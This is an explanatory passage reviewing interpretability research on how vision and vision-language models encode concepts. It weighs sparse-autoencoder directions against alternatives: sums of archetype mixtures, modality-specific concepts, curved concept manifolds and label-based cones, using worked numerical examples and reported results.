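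Some pairs of concept vectors point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. This means the embeddings extend both ways along that line, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model represents white and black as opposites. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two vectors for any such line, where PCA would use one vector with positive and negative coefficients.

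Fel and colleagues also tested whether concepts that occur together have similar vectors. The correlation was 0.28, so one quantity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. Even this weak relation may come from the method. If you multiply each pair's co-occurrence by the dot product of its vectors and add up the results, you get the total squared length of the reconstructions, which can't be negative. The researchers point out that this could produce a positive relation in any method that rebuilds embeddings by addition.

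Three concepts were active throughout the data set and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. They conflict with the assumption that every concept is rare.

### Embeddings as sums of mixtures

These observations led Fel and colleagues to propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, named after an operation that adds every point of one set to every point of another. It divides concepts into groups, such as animals, colours and textures. Each group has a set of typical points, or archetypes, and an embedding is the sum of one mixture from each of a few groups:

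a = Σ_g Σⱼ z_gj p_gj, with z_gj ≥ 0 and Σⱼ z_gj = 1 for every group g in use,

where p_gj is archetype j of group g. In two dimensions, let the colour group have "white" at (1, 0) and "brown" at (3, 0), and let the animal group have "rabbit" at (0, 2) and "fox" at (0, 4). A light brown rabbit is half white and half brown, which gives (2, 0), plus "rabbit", which gives (2, 2). All possible embeddings fill a square with corners at (1, 2) and (3, 4). If concepts were directions, (6, 2) would be twice as brown as (3, 2). Under this hypothesis, (6, 2) is outside the region and may not mean anything.

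The main theoretical argument is based on attention, the operation that mixes information between patches. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from all the patches, with positive weights that add up to 1. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the result is a sum of mixtures. However, the vectors being mixed change from one image to the next, whereas the hypothesis requires archetypes, such as "rabbit", that many images share. The layer also adds the result to the previous embedding and applies further operations, which may not preserve this form.

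The researchers offer three pieces of evidence from DINOv2. First, a straight line between two patch embeddings soon moves away from all real embeddings, while a path through neighbouring embeddings stays close to them. The path stays close because of how they built it. The straight line's departure is harder to explain under the simplest form of the hypothesis. Sums of mixtures over fixed groups fill a convex region, like the square in the example, and such a region contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits only if different patches use different groups, which the hypothesis allows, or if real embeddings leave much of the region empty.

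Second, mixtures of about ten archetypes rebuilt the patches of a single image as accurately as the SAE did. But the researchers fitted the archetypes separately to each image, while the SAE had one dictionary for all images. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, so the result mainly shows that the patches of one image lie close to a low-dimensional region. They had already found this with PCA, and it remained true after they removed the directions that encode a patch's position. The test also used only one group of archetypes, so it did not examine whether embeddings are sums of several mixtures.

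Third, archetypes that tended to occur together formed clusters. This fits the idea of groups, but objects and textures that often appear in the same photographs would form clusters too.

Fel and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and specific to one model, and do not claim that it contradicts the idea of concepts as directions. They also prove that the groups are generally not unique. The square in the example is the sum of one horizontal and one vertical segment, each 2 long, but also of two horizontal segments of length 1 and the same vertical one. The final embeddings therefore cannot show whether there is one colour group or two. The researchers suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide.

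### Image concepts and text concepts

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) asked how models that embed both images and text divide the space between the two. They trained SAEs with 4,096 concept vectors on embeddings of COCO photographs and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2.

A concept's energy is its average coefficient. In SigLIP2, 512 concepts had about 99% of the total energy, and the remaining 3,584 shared about 1%. A concept can have low energy because it is weak or because it is rare. For example, a concept with a coefficient of 0.5 on one embedding in 10,000 and zero on the rest has an energy of 0.00005. Some low-energy concepts had clear meanings, such as yaks.

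High-energy concepts were much more stable than concepts overall. Across five training runs on SigLIP2, the average cosine between matched concept vectors was 0.16 for all concepts but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest energy in each run. This may be because concepts with large coefficients have more influence on the training loss. Alternatively, a direction common to all images or all captions may inflate the cosines, as one did for uncentred DINOv2 embeddings.

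To find out whether concepts belong to images or text, the researchers defined the modality score of concept i as

E_image(zᵢ) / (E_image(zᵢ) + E_text(zᵢ)),

where E_image and E_text are its average coefficients over images and over captions. A concept that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and nearly all the energy belonged to concepts with such extreme scores.

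The angles suggest that the models do not represent images and text with separate concepts. The researchers projected all embeddings onto each concept vector and tested how well this separated images from captions. An accuracy of 1 means the vector points along a difference between the two, and 0.5 means it is no better than guessing. Many concept vectors scored close to 0.5, although those with the highest energy often scored close to 1.

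### How a shared direction becomes an image concept

The explanation is that the SAE keeps only the highest scores. Let u be a unit vector that points from captions towards images, and let e be a perpendicular unit vector for "dog". A photograph of a dog has the embedding 0.8e + 0.6u, and its caption has 0.8e − 0.6u. Suppose the dictionary contains two versions of "dog":

c₁ = 0.995e + 0.1u and c₂ = 0.995e − 0.1u.

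The photograph has a dot product of 0.86 with c₁ and 0.74 with c₂, and the caption has 0.74 with c₁ and 0.86 with c₂. If the encoder uses these vectors as its weights and keeps only the highest score, c₁ is active only on the photograph and c₂ only on the caption. The modality scores of c₁ and c₂ are then 1 and 0, although the two vectors have a cosine of 0.98 with each other and are almost perpendicular to u.

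The same effect can appear in a single concept vector. Papadimitriou and colleagues plot the dot products of one such vector with image and caption embeddings. The two distributions overlap heavily, but only captions exceed the threshold for activating the concept, so a small difference between the distributions becomes an all-or-nothing difference in the coefficients.

To find pairs such as c₁ and c₂, the researchers defined a bridge score that combines co-occurrence with angle:

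Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ for an image times zⱼ for its caption) × (cᵢ·cⱼ).

If one image–caption pair in ten is about a dog, the bridge score of c₁ and c₂ is about 0.07. In the real embeddings, an image concept for surfboards had high scores with a cluster of related caption concepts. Frequent concepts can also score highly without being related in meaning. An image concept with a coefficient of 0.5 on every photograph and a text concept with 0.5 on every caption have an average product of 0.25, even though neither depends on the content. Recomputing the scores with shuffled captions would reveal such cases.

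Using a different SAE, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) later found a different split of roles among concepts in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. They assumed that a truly shared concept has the same average energy in images and text, and trained their SAE to encourage this. In their dictionaries, a small number of concepts active on both images and text carried all the information that aligns images with captions. Concepts active on only images or only text accounted for the gap between the image and text regions of the embedding space, and removing them closed the gap without harming performance.

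The training objective favours shared concepts, so finding them is weak evidence that the model has them. The removal result is stronger evidence because it tests what the embeddings can still do afterwards. At the least, the comparison shows that the modality score depends on both the SAE and the model.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may not fit on a single direction. Hue, for example, runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. A model might represent it as a circle, with similar hues next to each other, and a circle needs two dimensions.

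An SAE can describe a circle of hues in several ways. Four vectors, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), rebuild every point exactly with at most two active at a time. Twelve vectors spaced 30 degrees apart can each cover a narrow range of hues, and with only one active, the squared error is at most 6.7% of the point's squared length. Someone who reads these 12 concepts one by one will find "orange" and "yellow", but nothing in the list shows that the 12 form a circle.

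*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a manifold, which is a curve, a curved surface or the equivalent in more dimensions. In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of concept vectors can rebuild all of it, and tiles it if different concepts cover different parts. In a mixed case, which they call dilution, many concepts overlap and no small group is enough to rebuild the manifold.

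The first test used artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. SAEs with 512 concept vectors captured the shapes best with about four active concepts per data point. With fewer active concepts, the SAEs broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, they diluted them.

The researchers then trained five types of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, whose representations of colours, dates and temperatures form smooth curves. Moving a representation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output just as gradually, so the curves affect what the model does. No type of SAE captured them compactly. For calendar years, some concepts were active for years with the same last digit, while others encoded the decade.

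Angles were a poor guide to which concepts belonged together. The researchers had more success with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records whether each concept is active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and assigns each combination the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of concepts. The hᵢ account for how often each concept is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two concepts tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the influence of the other concepts. In the hue example, "orange" and "blue" would have a negative J because one patch is rarely both, and this exclusion is a clue that they belong to the same circle.

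On three known curves, J and a simpler measure of co-occurrence grouped the concepts correctly, while cosine similarity did not. This test used only three concepts per curve. Using J, the researchers also found a curve they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

None of these experiments used an image model. Hue, size and viewing angle vary continuously in photographs, so similar curves are plausible in CLIP and DINOv2, but the Llama results do not establish this.

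### A cone for each concept

Li and colleagues used image embeddings to test another alternative to single directions. In SLiCC, each labelled concept has a cone made of the non-negative combinations of 5 to 20 vectors. During training, a concept's vectors can be active only if the image has that concept's label.

Representing "animal" as a cone of directions makes it possible to find more pictures of the same kind of animal. With a single vector, the animal component of every query would be a multiple of that vector, so a search by cosine similarity would return the same images in the same order for a dog and a horse.

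Li and colleagues trained SLiCC on 20,000 COCO photographs with 12 general labels such as "animal". They then searched for images that matched a query's general label or one of 80 finer labels, such as "dog", which the method had not seen in training. The score is 1 if all of the top 20 results are relevant, and it gives more credit for relevant images near the top:

| Search by | CLIP, general | CLIP, finer | DINOv2, general | DINOv2, finer |
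|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 0.794 | 0.694 | 0.793 | 0.698 |
| SLiCC component | 0.950 | 0.785 | 0.984 | 0.785 |
| SLiCC component, autoencoder version | 0.975 | 0.810 | 0.990 | 0.787 |
| Autoencoder version, negative coefficients allowed | 0.936 | 0.664 | 0.983 | 0.700 |

The improvement on the finer labels shows that the components preserve differences between animals. Without the non-negativity constraint, the finer scores fall to about the level of a search by whole embeddings. But SLiCC has an advantage over that baseline because it learns from labels. When CLIP predicted the labels instead, the autoencoder version still scored 0.891 on general labels but 0.689 on finer ones, no better than with the whole embedding.

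Some of the gain may also come from the animal's surroundings. In the second row of the table, the method fits the "animal" cone to the whole query embedding and ignores other concepts, so the component can include anything that resembles the cone, such as a field around a horse. Fitting all of the query's labelled concepts together should isolate the animal better, but it lowered CLIP's finer score from 0.785 to 0.739. In artificial collages of unrelated pictures, where the surroundings don't help identify the animal, the joint fit raised the score from 0.658 to 0.721.

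### The case for single directions

Defenders of single directions can reply that a cone is a group of directions that share a label. The vectors within SLiCC's groups were nearly perpendicular (average cosine −0.056), as expected if each represented a separate, narrower concept. "Animal" might then be a category that people apply to the directions for dogs, horses and cows.

A similar reply works for curves, since a direction for "orange" correctly, if incompletely, describes part of the hue circle. Bhalla and colleagues accept that an SAE with a low reconstruction error must preserve the geometry, but they object that the geometry is hard to see in individual concepts and that changing one coefficient can move an embedding off the curve. Their model of representations also includes single directions as a special case, so evidence that some concepts are curved does not mean that all are.

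Directions are also useful in practice. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* added and subtracted vectors in CLIP's space for classification, image search and reducing bias. These successes show that straight lines are a good enough approximation for those tasks, though there may still be some curvature.

Li and colleagues did not compare SLiCC with a dictionary that has one vector for each of COCO's 80 finer labels, though this would be informative. If that dictionary were as good as the "animal" cone at finding dogs and horses, a longer list of directions would be enough for this task. A cone would still have an advantage if it also captured differences that none of the labels describe, such as whether a dog is running or sleeping.
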